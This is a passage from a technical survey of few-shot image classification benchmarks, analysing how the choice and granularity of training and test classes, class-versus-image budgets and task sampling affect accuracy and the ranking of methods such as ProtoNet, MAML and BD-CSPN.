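The diversity and difficulty of the training classes may also matter. Sbai and colleagues ranked the pool classes by diversity (how much the features vary within a class) and by difficulty (how often a network trained on the whole pool misclassifies a class's validation images). They then trained on 64 classes from each tenth of the ranking, keeping their average distance to the test classes the same. Accuracy still varied by about five points. Easy classes with slightly below-average diversity gave the best features, and very diverse ones such as "arabesque" did worse.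 If the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes are on average easier or more uniform than the rest of the collection, that alone could produce a gap of 3.5 points, but it could hardly produce the 32-point gap on CUB.

### Choosing the closest and the most distant classes

To test similarity more directly, Sbai and colleagues trained on either the pool classes closest to miniImageNet's test classes or the most distant ones, with 900 images per class. They measured closeness in three ways. The first compared average features, which they call oracle features, from a network trained on the entire labelled pool. The second used features from MoCo, a network that learned from ImageNet images without labels. The third used no images, only the path between two classes in WordNet and their depth in the hierarchy.

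By all three measures, training on the closest classes gave the highest accuracy and training on the most distant ones gave the lowest. Selecting classes with oracle features produced similar gaps for ProtoNet, matching networks and smaller backbones. For these weaker systems, accuracy peaked before the number of training classes reached its maximum, so adding more distant classes eventually lowered accuracy.

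Sbai and colleagues point out that most advanced methods of the time improved on a baseline like the cosine classifier by only a few points. In the table, replacing ProtoNet with the cosine classifier adds only 5.3 points on miniImageNet's official classes, a sixth of the gain on CUB from training on bird classes instead of random ones.

The size of the measured effect depends on how closeness is measured, and the oracle features gave the largest differences. These features come from a network already trained on every candidate class, so computing them requires labels for seven million images, and Sbai and colleagues acknowledge that they are of no practical use. Closeness measured this way also depends partly on what the network has learned to treat as similar. WordNet distances don't depend on any network, and they show a smaller effect in the same direction. Selecting classes by distance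 also changes other properties, including diversity, because the most diverse classes in the pool tend to lie closer to miniImageNet's test classes than the least diverse. This experiment didn't hold diversity constant, whereas the one on diversity and difficulty held each property constant while varying the other.

### More classes or more images of each

Labelling costs money, so the designer of a training set has to choose between many classes with few images each and few classes with many. Sbai and colleagues fixed the budget at 38,400 images, the size of miniImageNet's training set, and varied the number of classes drawn at random from the pool. On miniImageNet, the cosine classifier did best with around 384 classes of 100 images, scoring about five points higher than with miniImageNet's own division of 64 classes of 600. With 64 random classes of 600 images, it would therefore score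 roughly 80%, slightly more than with the official classes.

The best way to divide the training images into classes differs between test sets and methods. On CUB, the best division has more classes and very few images of each, which Sbai and colleagues attribute to the fine distinctions needed between bird species. On miniImageNet, ProtoNet and matching networks did best with as few as 30 images per class, or about 1,280 classes. MiniImageNet's own division is therefore further from the optimum for these two methods than for the cosine classifier, and the methods' ranking could change under a different division.

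Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, explain why an optimum exists and how it should move as the budget grows. Let K be the number of training classes and n the number of images in each, with Kn = N fixed. Apart from terms that don't change under this constraint, their upper bound on the error in a new task has the form

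$$\frac{A}{\sqrt K}+\frac{B}{\sqrt n}=\frac{A}{\sqrt K}+\frac{B\sqrt K}{\sqrt N},$$

where A and B depend on the source of the images and on the new task. The left-hand term falls as classes are added, while the other rises because each class gets fewer images. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

$$K^*=\frac{A}{B}\sqrt N,\qquad n^*=\frac{B}{A}\sqrt N .$$

The best number of classes and the best number of images per class both grow in proportion to the square root of the budget. By this rule, a budget ten times larger would move miniImageNet's optimum from 384 classes of 100 images to about 1,214 classes of 316.

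Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the rule, although the division that minimises an upper bound on the error may not minimise the error. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of ImageNet and fitted a new final layer for each of six other datasets. An intermediate division was best at each budget, and choosing the number of classes by the rule improved accuracy by about two points on average. Their tests were not few-shot, so the rule's constants may not apply to few-shot tests.

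### Splitting and merging the labels of the same images

Training on more classes might help because their images cover more of the visual world, or because a network that has to make more distinctions learns better features. To separate these explanations, Sbai and colleagues kept the images and changed only their labels. They split each class by dividing its images in half along the direction in which their features vary most, and repeated this to get finer labels. Two rounds of splitting turn 96 classes of 400 images into 384 classes of 100. They merged classes by pairing those with the closest average features.

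Splitting classes raised accuracy when the training set had fewer classes than the optimum, and merging them raised it when the set had more. At the optimum, both splitting and merging lowered accuracy. On a larger ImageNet benchmark with 389 training classes and 250-way tasks, splitting every class into eight raised 5-shot accuracy from 78.15% to 80.30%, where an answer counted as right if the true class was among the top five guesses. Training on the whole pool gave 88.50%. In the 1-shot test, the same split raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

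Sbai and colleagues conclude that training with more classes improves the features even when the images are the same. Their use of oracle features to split the classes weakens that conclusion. Those features came from a network trained on seven million labelled images, so a model trained on the new labels learns partly from that network. With MoCo features, merging classes still helped but splitting them did not, and with random features neither gave a significant improvement. These results are what one would expect if much of the benefit of splitting came from the oracle.

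Experiments with human-made labels avoid this problem. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, a version of the full collection, then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes. It coarsened the training labels by replacing each one with a broader WordNet category, such as a breed with its species. Accuracy was highest with the finest labels and fell as they became coarser. With only about 1,000 categories left, pretraining on the extra images improved accuracy little over training on the target dataset alone. The follow-up, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), reports the same experiment. The result shows that finer labels can help without an oracle, although it comes from fine-tuning on a full dataset rather than learning from five labelled images.

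Coarse labels can be better than fine ones for some purposes. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) relabelled ImageNet into between 2 and 64 broad classes and found that networks trained on eight classes matched human judgements of similarity better than networks trained on 1,000. They did not measure few-shot accuracy. Labels derived from CLIP's features worked better than eight categories defined by hand, which again suggests that labels made by a strong network carry some of the information it has learned.

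### How error falls as training classes are added

Without a fixed budget, adding classes also adds images. Luo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, trained ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using every image of each chosen class and repeating each size five times. They applied the nearest-class-mean rule to tasks from nine other datasets. Average error fell as a power law in the number of training classes C,

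$$E(C)\approx a\,C^{-b},\qquad \log E\approx\log a-b\log C,$$

so each doubling of C multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). The correlation between log C and log E was −0.999 for an ordinary classifier and −0.995 for ProtoNet. Correlations this strong are easier to get than they look, because almost any smooth decline will be nearly straight over a limited range. They don't establish that the law continues beyond 1,000 classes.

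Luo and colleagues also kept all 1,000 classes and varied the number of images in each. For the ordinary classifier and ProtoNet, adding images soon stopped helping much, and adding classes was far more effective for the same amount of data. For MoCo, which trains without labels, adding images and adding classes worked about equally well. If more classes helped mainly by covering more of the visual world, MoCo should also have gained more from added classes than from added images. This result supports Sbai and colleagues' view that the extra distinctions matter in themselves, without relying on oracle features.

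The ordinary classifier also improved faster than ProtoNet as the training set grew, although the two performed similarly on small training sets. On Omniglot's handwritten characters and ISIC's skin lesions, however, the error first fell and then rose as the ImageNet training set grew. A ProtoNet trained on Omniglot gets close to zero error on new characters, so recognizing them isn't hard for a network with suitable training classes.

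In *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers*, Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021) raised the number of ImageNet training classes to 800 while holding the total number of training images constant. The gains levelled off after about 200 classes, whereas Luo and colleagues later found a straight line. The two results are compatible because each class added in the 2021 experiment left fewer images for the others, so the power law describes classes and images growing together. Prato and colleagues also found that the kind of class matters. Extra classes from COCO, a collection of images of everyday objects, helped on every test set, but extra kinds of fungi on average did not.

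### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, repeated the swap of training data on a wider range of images. They used eight datasets, from natural photographs to music notation and medical scans, and trained ProtoNet and two similar methods on either other classes of the test dataset or a different dataset. Compared with no pretraining, training on other classes of the test dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points, and training on a different dataset raised it by 23.75. The difference of 9.66 points estimates how much a standard benchmark overstates the accuracy of a method that will have no related training classes in real use.

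On natural photographs, the difference was much smaller, at 2.98 points for CIFAR-FS and 2.02 for miniImageNet. Training classes may still matter more there than these differences suggest. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues reduced all images to 40 by 40 pixels, and even miniImageNet's own training classes gained only 9.97 points over no pretraining, so there was little gain to lose by training on another dataset. The averages also combine tasks with different results. In 20-way tasks on natural photographs, training on another dataset was on average worse than no pretraining.

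Accuracy also depended on which other dataset supplied the training classes, and a dataset's own training classes are not always the best. In 20-way 5-shot tasks on Omniglot, training on its own classes gave 61.7% accuracy, while training on the seven other datasets gave between 45.5% and 72.6%. Fine-tuning on the support set reduced the accuracy lost by training on a different dataset, adding 7.69 points on average in that case and 1.37 after training within the same dataset.

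These three methods date from 2016 to 2018. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, tested a newer kind of system. It is a transformer that reads the labelled support images and a query image as one sequence and predicts the query's class without changing its weights. They trained it on three sizes of Meta-Album, a collection of small datasets from many domains. Micro has 20 classes per dataset and 40 images per class. Mini also has 40 images per class but includes all the classes, up to 706 per dataset. Extended has the same classes as Mini but several times as many images. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent on six outside test sets, with a version trained on ImageNet for comparison.

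| Training data | CIFAR-FS | CUB | Aircraft | Meta-iNat | EuroSat | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 60.47 | 62.17 | 29.26 | 58.38 | 63.70 | 25.69 |
| Mini | 79.01 | 88.94 | 39.73 | 74.10 | 78.40 | 31.38 |
| Extended | 76.25 | 90.39 | 40.88 | 75.15 | 79.31 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 85.27 | 79.64 | 38.24 | 76.10 | 56.70 | 27.90 |

Training on Mini instead of Micro raises accuracy by 6 to 27 points, while going from Mini to Extended adds at most 1.5 points and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-FS. Mini has more images as well as more classes than Micro, but the number of images is unlikely to explain the first gain, because Extended adds far more images with little effect. The kind of class also matters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million images, yet training on it gives accuracy 22 points lower on EuroSat's satellite photographs than training on Mini, which includes satellite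 images. Training on ImageNet works best on CIFAR-FS, whose classes overlap heavily with ImageNet's. All four versions use a fixed ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so only the transformer's training data varies, and the backbone had already been trained on some of the test classes.

*Prompt the Unseen* (2025) comes closer to holding the amount of training data fixed. It used a model that connects images to language, and trained the layer between the two on reduced datasets that either dropped whole classes or kept every class with fewer images in each. Keeping every class gave better results on labels absent from training at every size from 50% down to 1% of the data, and halving the data this way reduced accuracy very little.

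## How alike the classes in a task are

Hard class splits often make the test classes more similar to each other as well as more distant from the training classes. Measuring the effect of similarity alone requires a definition of granularity, which Cui, Gu and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*. Before that, "fine-grained" usually meant that a dataset had narrow labels, such as bird species or aircraft models, whether or not the photographs were hard to tell apart.

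### A score for granularity

The granularity score depends on the labelled images and on how the distance between any two of them is measured, for example between their feature vectors. Cui and colleagues set three axioms for the score. It must not fall if images of the same class move closer together and images of different classes move further apart. Renumbering the classes must not change it, nor must multiplying every distance by the same positive number. The score runs from 0 for the finest datasets to 1 for the coarsest, although the word "granularity" might suggest the reverse.

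Several formulas fit these requirements, and they chose one called RankM. It represents each class by its medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others in the class. For each image i, it sorts the medoids of all k classes from nearest to farthest and records the position R_i of the image's own class. With n images in total,

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{R_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{R_n}\right),\qquad \text{RankM}=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,(1-A).$$

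For example, a task might have four images in two classes. Three images are closest to their own class's medoid and the fourth is closer to the other class's medoid, so the ranks are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The average A of the reciprocal ranks is 0.875 and the factor k/(k − 1) is 2, so the score is 1 − 2 × (1 − 0.875) = 0.75.

Three of the four images (75%) are also closest to the right medoid. The two figures match because, with two classes, RankM always equals the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest medoid. With more classes, RankM also gives partial credit for near misses. Its 0.998 correlation with classification accuracy on versions of CIFAR with coarser and finer labels is less surprising given that RankM is nearly an accuracy itself.

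The proof that RankM satisfies the first axiom has a gap because it assumes that each class keeps the same medoid when the distances change. If some distances within a class shrink, a different image may become the medoid, and an image that was close to the old medoid may be far from the new one. The score can then fall, which violates the axiom, though this probably matters little in practice.

Cui and colleagues chose among five candidate formulas by labelling CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses, then replacing each superclass in turn with its five classes. Every replacement makes the labels finer, so a formula's score should fall each time. It did for four of the five formulas, and RankM fell the most smoothly. Part of that fall comes from having more classes. If the features carried no information and every rank were equally likely, RankM would average 0.50 with two classes, 0.21 with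 ten and 0.04 with a hundred.

A dataset's RankM score also depends on the network that supplies the features. Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds, scores as much coarser with features learned from ImageNet than with features learned from iNaturalist, a collection of wild plants and animals. NABirds, a collection of bird species, scores as coarser with the iNaturalist features.

### Fine and coarse subsets of one dataset

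Granularity varies widely within a dataset. Cui and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of classes and built two subsets, each with a quarter of the classes. The coarse subset ("sweet taster") starts with the most distinct pair and repeatedly adds the class that is most distinct, on average, from those already chosen. The fine subset ("bitter taster") starts with several very similar pairs and repeatedly adds the class with the closest match to any class already chosen. Starting with several pairs lets the fine subset include more than one cluster of similar classes, with clusters such as sparrows and warblers.

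Cui and colleagues found that ten species from CUB's coarse subset scored as coarser than CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, ships and trucks. They could enlarge the subset to 46 species before its score fell to CIFAR-10's. The number of classes can't explain this, since adding classes lowers the score. CIFAR-10's low score may partly reflect the low resolution of its images, which are only 32 pixels wide. When Cui and colleagues reduced the resolution of other datasets, the scores changed enough to alter the datasets' order.

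The few-shot tests use a fine and a coarse version of miniImageNet, both built from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent on 5-way 1-shot tasks. A relation network learns how to compare images instead of using a fixed distance.

| Training classes | Test classes | MAML | ProtoNet | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 44.3 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
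| miniImageNet | fine | 34.3 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| miniImageNet | coarse | 50.1 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| fine | fine | 32.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| coarse | coarse | 57.2 | 61.3 | 58.8 |

With the same training classes, accuracy is 16 to 20 points higher on the coarse test classes than on the fine ones. On the fine test classes, all three methods score slightly lower after training on fine classes than after training on miniImageNet. Finer labels on the same images can improve a network's features, but this comparison changes the images too.

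The relation network leads in the first four rows of Cui and colleagues' table, but ProtoNet leads by 2.5 points when both training and testing use coarse classes. This contradicts their statement that the ranking of the methods never changes. The table has no confidence intervals, so the reversal may be noise.

### Bathtubs and cabbages

RankM describes a whole dataset, but few-shot accuracy is measured on individual tasks. A dataset with many similar classes can still produce tasks whose five classes are all unlike each other. In *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, Bennequin, Tami and colleagues showed how often this happens in tieredImageNet. One of their examples is a task with a bathtub, a cabbage, a pizza, a cardoon (a relative of the artichoke) and a schipperke (a small Belgian dog).

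They measured the similarity of two classes by their positions in WordNet, using the Jiang–Conrath distance. Let |c| be the number of images in class c, and let a be the most specific category that contains both classes. Then

$$D(c_1,c_2)=2\ln|a|-\ln|c_1|-\ln|c_2|.$$

Two breeds of terrier share a small category, so the distance D between them is short. A terrier and a bathtub share only a broad category that includes most of the dataset, so they are far apart. The *coarsity* κ of a task is the mean of D² over all pairs of classes in it. Unlike RankM, coarsity requires no network. Bennequin and colleagues chose this distance because earlier work had found that it tracks visual similarity on ImageNet.

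When all classes have the same number of images, the class sizes cancel out, and D is 2 ln m for two classes whose shared category spans m classes. If that category spans 10 classes, the pair contributes (2 ln 10)² = 21.2 to the average. A pair that shares only the root, which spans all 160 test classes, contributes (2 ln 160)² = 103, the highest value possible.

The task with the bathtub and the cabbage has a coarsity of 85.1, the median for tasks drawn uniformly. A task has this coarsity if every pair of its classes shares a category of about 101 classes. Bennequin and colleagues also give an example with a coarsity of 15.8, which corresponds to shared categories of about seven classes. None of their uniformly drawn tasks had a coarsity that low.

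### A sampler that favours related classes

To get a wider range of tasks from the same 160 classes, Bennequin and colleagues replaced the uniform draw with a semantic task sampler. It picks the first class of each task with a strong preference for classes that have appeared least often so far. It then adds classes one at a time. If C is the set of classes already in the task and o_j counts how often class j has appeared in earlier tasks, class j gets the weight

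$$w_j=\exp\!\left(-\beta\,\frac{o_j}{\max_k o_k}\right)\prod_{i\in C}e^{-\alpha D(c_i,c_j)}.$$

The product makes classes related to those already chosen more likely to be selected, and the factor in front prevents classes with many close relatives from appearing far more often than isolated ones.

Bennequin and colleagues used α = 0.383 and β = 100. With equal class sizes, a candidate that shares a 10-class category with the first class is about eight times as likely to come next as one that shares only the root. But there are many more unrelated candidates, so the second class is often unrelated and many tasks remain mixed. Once a task has four related classes, a fifth related class is about 4,900 times as likely to come next as any one unrelated class. The balancing factor multiplies a class's weight by 0.37 if its count is higher than another's by 1% of the largest count.

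They drew 10,000 tasks this way, removed duplicates and kept 5,000. They then tested six methods on a single ResNet-12 backbone, trained as an ordinary classifier on tieredImageNet's 351 training classes. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the methods, with the tasks sorted into quarters by coarsity. BD-CSPN is a transductive method that corrects the class means.

| Method | Finest quarter | Second | Third | Coarsest quarter | All 5,000 tasks | Uniform draw |
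|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, 1-shot | 42.01 | 51.11 | 56.35 | 62.88 | 53.10 | 65.24 |
| BD-CSPN, 1-shot | 46.69 | 57.50 | 63.80 | 71.95 | 59.99 | 74.55 |
| ProtoNet, 5-shot | 59.72 | 68.95 | 74.05 | 80.41 | 70.77 | 82.79 |
| BD-CSPN, 5-shot | 61.23 | 70.47 | 75.94 | 82.38 | 72.50 | 84.70 |

Accuracy rises with coarsity for every method, and the uniform draw gives higher scores than even the coarsest quarter of the new tasks.

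The last two columns are the best evidence so far that granularity affects accuracy independently of train-test distance. Both use the same backbone and the same 160 test classes, and each class appears about equally often in either set of tasks, so the average distance from the training classes is almost the same. Only the grouping of classes into tasks changes, and this lowers the accuracy of all six methods by 12 to 15 points. The comparison between quarters is weaker evidence, because classes with many close relatives probably appear more often in the finest quarter, and those classes may also differ from the others in their distance from the training classes.

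The ranking of the six methods hardly changes from quarter to quarter, but the gaps between them do change. In the 1-shot test, BD-CSPN leads ProtoNet by 9.1 points on the coarsest quarter and by 4.7 on the finest. The smaller lead on the finest quarter makes sense because BD-CSPN relies on how the query images cluster, and clusters of similar classes overlap.

*Expert Training* (2020) reports a similar pattern on a variant of tieredImageNet, with tasks selected by the meaning of their classes. Meta-SGD, a method related to MAML, scored 81.92% on easy 5-way 5-shot tasks, 67.46% on random ones and 58.59% on hard ones. The paper's improved training added 2.8 points on the easy tasks, 0.9 on the random ones and 4.4 on the hard ones. An ordinary benchmark, which uses random tasks, would have shown only the 0.9-point gain. But the confidence intervals are about ±1.5 to ±2.7 points, so the three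 gains may not really differ.

### Five species of fungus, or a hundred

Bennequin and colleagues proposed a second benchmark, based on Danish Fungi 2020, in which almost every task is fine-grained. The dataset has 295,938 photographs of 1,604 classes of fungi and similar organisms, with a seven-level taxonomy and no classes in common with ImageNet. They used the whole dataset to test a ResNet-18 backbone trained on ImageNet, and drew the classes uniformly. They tried 100-way tasks as well as the usual 5-way ones. The "top five" column counts an answer as right if the true class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

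| Method | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 100-way 1-shot | 100-way 5-shot | 100-way 5-shot, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 37.55 | 60.53 | 7.81 | 17.69 | 40.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.00 | 65.06 | 9.70 | 19.60 | 44.25 |
| BD-CSPN | 47.81 | 66.32 | 9.75 | 19.52 | 41.79 |
| TIM | 40.73 | 62.89 | 8.36 | 18.53 | 41.47 |
| PT-MAP | 52.08 | 66.78 | 9.54 | 18.50 | 43.36 |

Even on this dataset, PT-MAP scored higher on tasks with less closely related classes, which suggests that coarsity is informative within a narrow subject too.

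Bennequin and colleagues write that the methods "dramatically fail" with 100 classes. The scores are too low for a dependable product, but some drop was inevitable, since guessing would score 20% with five classes and 1% with 100. If each wrong class had an independent chance of outscoring the right one, a method with 65% accuracy among five classes would almost never be right among 100. Fine-tuning still gets 19.6%, which means that some photographs are easy to classify even with many classes to choose from. Its top five guesses include the right species 44% of the time, which could be useful to someone who checks them against a field guide.

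PT-MAP, another transductive method, ranks last of six on 5-shot tieredImageNet tasks but first here on 5-way 5-shot tasks. With 100 classes, it falls behind fine-tuning, BD-CSPN and, very narrowly, TIM. Granularity probably doesn't explain PT-MAP's move from last to first, because it also ranks last on the finest quarter of the tieredImageNet tasks. The backbone and the subject changed as well, and either could favour a different method.

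### Why an earlier study found no clear link

Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) made the first attempt to relate granularity to difficulty in *Meta-Dataset*, a benchmark that combines ten image collections. They suspected that tasks with similar classes would be harder. To check, they drew pairs of ImageNet classes uniformly and measured each pair's coarseness by the height of its lowest common ancestor in WordNet, meaning the longest path from that ancestor down to either class. They found no significant trend among the test classes, but finer tasks were harder to some extent among the training classes.

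Their explanation is that the graph of training classes has a richer structure. They had split ImageNet by cutting out whole branches of WordNet, so all 130 test classes are kinds of "device", while the 712 training classes cover most of the rest. Pairs of devices vary less in similarity. The positive result on the training classes is also weak evidence about few-shot learning, since the models had already learned those classes.

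Bennequin and colleagues give two other reasons why their result differs from this one. First, they say the Jiang–Conrath distance is a more precise measure than height in the graph. This is plausible, because WordNet divides some subjects into many more levels than others, so the same number of steps can separate very similar classes or very different ones. Second, they say they kept granularity separate from the number of classes in a task. This reason doesn't apply to the analysis by Triantafillou and colleagues, because every task in it had two classes.

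For each ordinary ImageNet task in Meta-Dataset, the program picks a category at random and uses all the classes under it, up to 50. A narrow category gives a fine-grained task with few classes, and a broad one gives a coarse task with many. Similar classes lower accuracy while having fewer classes raises it, so the two effects partly cancel.

A study that draws tasks uniformly can also easily miss the link between coarsity and accuracy. When Bennequin and colleagues sorted uniformly drawn tieredImageNet tasks into quarters by coarsity, accuracy was about the same in each. The link appeared only after they deliberately produced enough fine-grained tasks.

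Labels such as "fine-grained" are a poor guide to difficulty when datasets also differ in other ways. On Meta-Dataset, a ProtoNet trained on ImageNet scored 85.27% on a fine-grained dataset of flower species but only 41.00% on everyday objects from COCO. The number of classes must account for some of this gap, since the flower tasks have at most about 15 classes and the COCO tasks can have up to 50. The COCO images are also cropped from larger scenes to show single objects, which are often small or partly hidden.

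### Hard tasks with the same classes

Tasks can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the similarity of their classes. In *Hard-Meta-Dataset++*, Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023) drew classes at random, as usual, and then searched for the support images that lowered accuracy the most. They explicitly set fine-grained classes aside as a separate source of difficulty.

The search starts with a fixed set of classes and query images, plus a pool of possible support images. Each image in the pool gets a weight, and ProtoNet's class means become weighted averages. A single step of gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the query images. A second step forces most weights towards zero, and the images with the highest remaining weights form the support set. An older method swapped images one at a time, recalculated the loss after each swap, and was at least 20 times slower as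 a result.

Basu and colleagues collected 2,400 hard tasks this way, from nine of Meta-Dataset's collections and three others. Every leading method they tried was at least 20 to 25 points less accurate on these tasks than on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks. They selected the tasks using one vision transformer, but networks with other designs and training data also did badly on them, so the difficulty is not specific to that network.

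Two of the added collections include notes on each photograph, which help explain the low scores. In CURE-OR, which shows objects from controlled angles, Basu and colleagues used query images taken from the front or back, and the search mostly chose support images taken from the side. In ORBIT, a collection of phone videos, support and query images differed more in problems such as blur and poor framing when the task was hard. The atypical teapot in the small example with owls, teapots and violins caused the same kind of mismatch.

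This kind of difficulty can also change how networks rank. When Basu and colleagues fine-tuned each network on the support set, CLIP's image encoder came sixth on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks but first on the hard ones. Another large transformer, trained on ImageNet-21K, lost about 30 points of accuracy on the hard tasks with fine-tuning and about 20 with class means, probably because an unrepresentative support set does more harm when the whole network adapts to it.

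*On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) compares methods on the easiest and hardest tasks of standard benchmarks. On tieredImageNet, ProtoNet with a ResNet backbone was best on the easy tasks, while R2D2, which fits a small ridge regression to each support set, was slightly better on the hard ones. On miniImageNet, replacing the four-layer backbone with a ResNet improved ProtoNet's average accuracy but not its accuracy on the hardest tasks. In both cases, average accuracy over all tasks is a misleading measure of performance on the hard ones.

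Worst-case tasks show how far accuracy can fall, but a benchmark built from them does not measure how often it falls that far in practice. Someone who photographs a few examples for a classifier is unlikely to choose the most misleading ones.

### Animals and birds in newer work

*CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, August 2026) shows a large gap between coarse and fine classes in a related setting, zero-shot classification, where a classifier has to recognise new classes from text alone. CAST fits a linear map from CLIP's text vector for each known class to an existing classifier's weights for that class. Applying the map to the description of a new class gives weights for that class. On animals, this works about as well as averaging the features of two labelled images per class.

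Heyden and colleagues combined 11 classifiers with four versions of CLIP's text encoder. Most pairings identified 60 to 80% of images of unseen animals in AWA2, a dataset covering 50 kinds of mammal. On unseen bird species in CUB, the figures were 22 to 36%. ShuffleNet, a very small network, scored well below both ranges.

They attribute the gap to how far a new class is from the known classes. They measure this distance as the sine of the angle between the new class's text vector and the nearest combination of the known classes' text vectors. The distance is 0 when the known classes fully account for the new one and 1 when they have nothing in common with it. Average accuracy across four datasets fell as this distance rose.

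Distance is probably not the whole explanation. Excluding ShuffleNet, the original classifiers scored 89 to 96% on the known animals but only 43 to 78% on the known birds, even though they had trained on labelled images of those birds. The birds were therefore harder to tell apart even with no distance between training and test classes. The standard splits also have 10 unseen animals and 50 unseen birds, so random guessing scores 10% on the animals and 2% on the birds. Relative to chance, the bird results are better than the animal results.

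Two other datasets in the same work also show that fine-grained labels alone don't determine accuracy. In a harder test, where an image may belong to a known or a new class, CAST identified 51.3% of images of new flower species, 46.2% of new animals, 32.4% of new birds, and only 18.2% of new classes in APY, a collection of everyday objects and animals. The finest and coarsest datasets were not at opposite ends of this range.

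In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) used networks trained only on ImageNet to group the images of 26 datasets by their features, without labelled examples, and compared the groups with the true classes. For networks trained without labels, agreement fell steadily as the class labels became finer, even with a score that corrects for chance. The size of the effect may differ when a classifier gets a few labelled images of each class.

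### Which tasks are realistic

Bennequin and colleagues argue that realistic tasks are fine-grained, and that nobody needs a classifier to distinguish classes as different as bathtubs and cabbages. They base this on their own industrial projects, which included finding a tool in a merchant's catalogue, identifying a floor covering for recycling, recognising dishes in a cafeteria and matching a printed circuit board to its reference number. In each project they had one to five images of some or all of the classes, and many of the classes looked alike. Accuracy on uniformly drawn tieredImageNet tasks would have been a poor predictor of accuracy on any of these projects.

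These projects make a good case for including fine-grained tasks, but they come from one team and all involve sorting items within a single trade. ORBIT, by contrast, contains 3,822 videos that people who are blind or have low vision recorded to develop systems they can teach to recognise their own belongings. Such a system may have to tell keys from a mug and a wallet. This task is coarse, but Basu and colleagues showed that it can still be difficult when the support videos are blurred or badly framed.

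The number of classes also affects how realistic a task is. A cafeteria's daily menu might have a dozen dishes, so a task with few classes would be fair. But a collector who finds an unknown mushroom has no list of five candidates, and Bennequin and colleagues note that recognising a fungus among many species makes far more sense than recognising it among five random ones. On that view, the classes in the usual 5-way test on fungi are realistically similar, but there are too few of them.

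## Twenty test classes and the ranking of methods

MiniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100 each have twenty test classes, and papers often claim that one method beats another because it scored a point or less higher on those classes. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) measured how often such a result would change with a different twenty test classes. They also checked whether the methods that do best on new classes also do best on familiar ones.

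### Why a random class split still shifts the tasks

In ordinary machine learning, splitting a collection of images at random gives training and test images from the same distribution. Few-shot methods learn from tasks, and splitting the classes at random does not give training and test tasks from the same distribution. This applies to miniImageNet, whose makers divided its classes without regard to category. If five-class tasks were drawn at random from all 100 classes, only about one in 200 would contain none of the 64 training classes, whereas every test task in the benchmark contains none of them.

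Setlur and colleagues prove a more general version, in which all the tasks come from a larger pool of classes. If the pool is small compared with the number of tasks, the training tasks cover most of it, and the test tasks are bound to share classes with them. If the pool is very large, the training tasks cover thousands of classes. MiniImageNet fits neither case, because training uses about a million tasks from the same 64 classes and the test tasks use none of those classes.

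To remove this shift, they tested networks on new images of the training classes. ImageNet had about 700 unused photographs for each of miniImageNet's training classes. The other benchmarks had no spare images, so for those they held back about a fifth of the images in each training class.

Such a test is mainly a diagnostic, since anyone with a network trained on those classes could use that network as an ordinary classifier. Setlur and colleagues also built two benchmarks for applications where new tasks resemble the training tasks. One uses FEMNIST, a handwriting collection, and treats each of about 3,500 writers as a task, so the system has to read a new person's characters from one example of each. The other uses shoe photographs from the retailer Zappos, and each task represents a shopper who likes shoes with a particular pair of attributes, such as a high heel and an ankle strap.

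### From first place to third

The table gives accuracy in percent for four methods. The SVM method fits a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest margin, to the features of each support set. The ridge method fits a ridge regression instead. First-order MAML is a version of MAML that needs less computation because it doesn't differentiate through the gradient steps. All the columns except the last are same-distribution tests.

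| Method | FEMNIST, 1-shot | Shoes, 10-shot | Shoes, 5-shot | Shoes, 5-shot, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 94.72 | 88.40 | 86.58 | 77.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge | 94.71 | 88.01 | 85.56 | 74.75 | 77.20 |
| SVM | 94.22 | 87.75 | 85.12 | 74.06 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | – | 81.90 | 80.14 | 69.85 | 75.96 |

ProtoNet beats the SVM method in every same-distribution test, by up to 3.6 points, but loses to it by 1.5 points on miniImageNet. ProtoNet's half-point lead on FEMNIST is about the size of the confidence intervals, so the shoe results are stronger evidence of its advantage.

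Shoes and ImageNet also differ in subject and in the number of classes per task, so the table alone doesn't show that unfamiliar classes caused this ranking reversal. When Setlur and colleagues tested the shoe networks on attributes absent from training, ProtoNet still led the SVM method, by 74.67% to 72.84% with five examples. The SVM method therefore doesn't always come out ahead when test tasks differ from training tasks.

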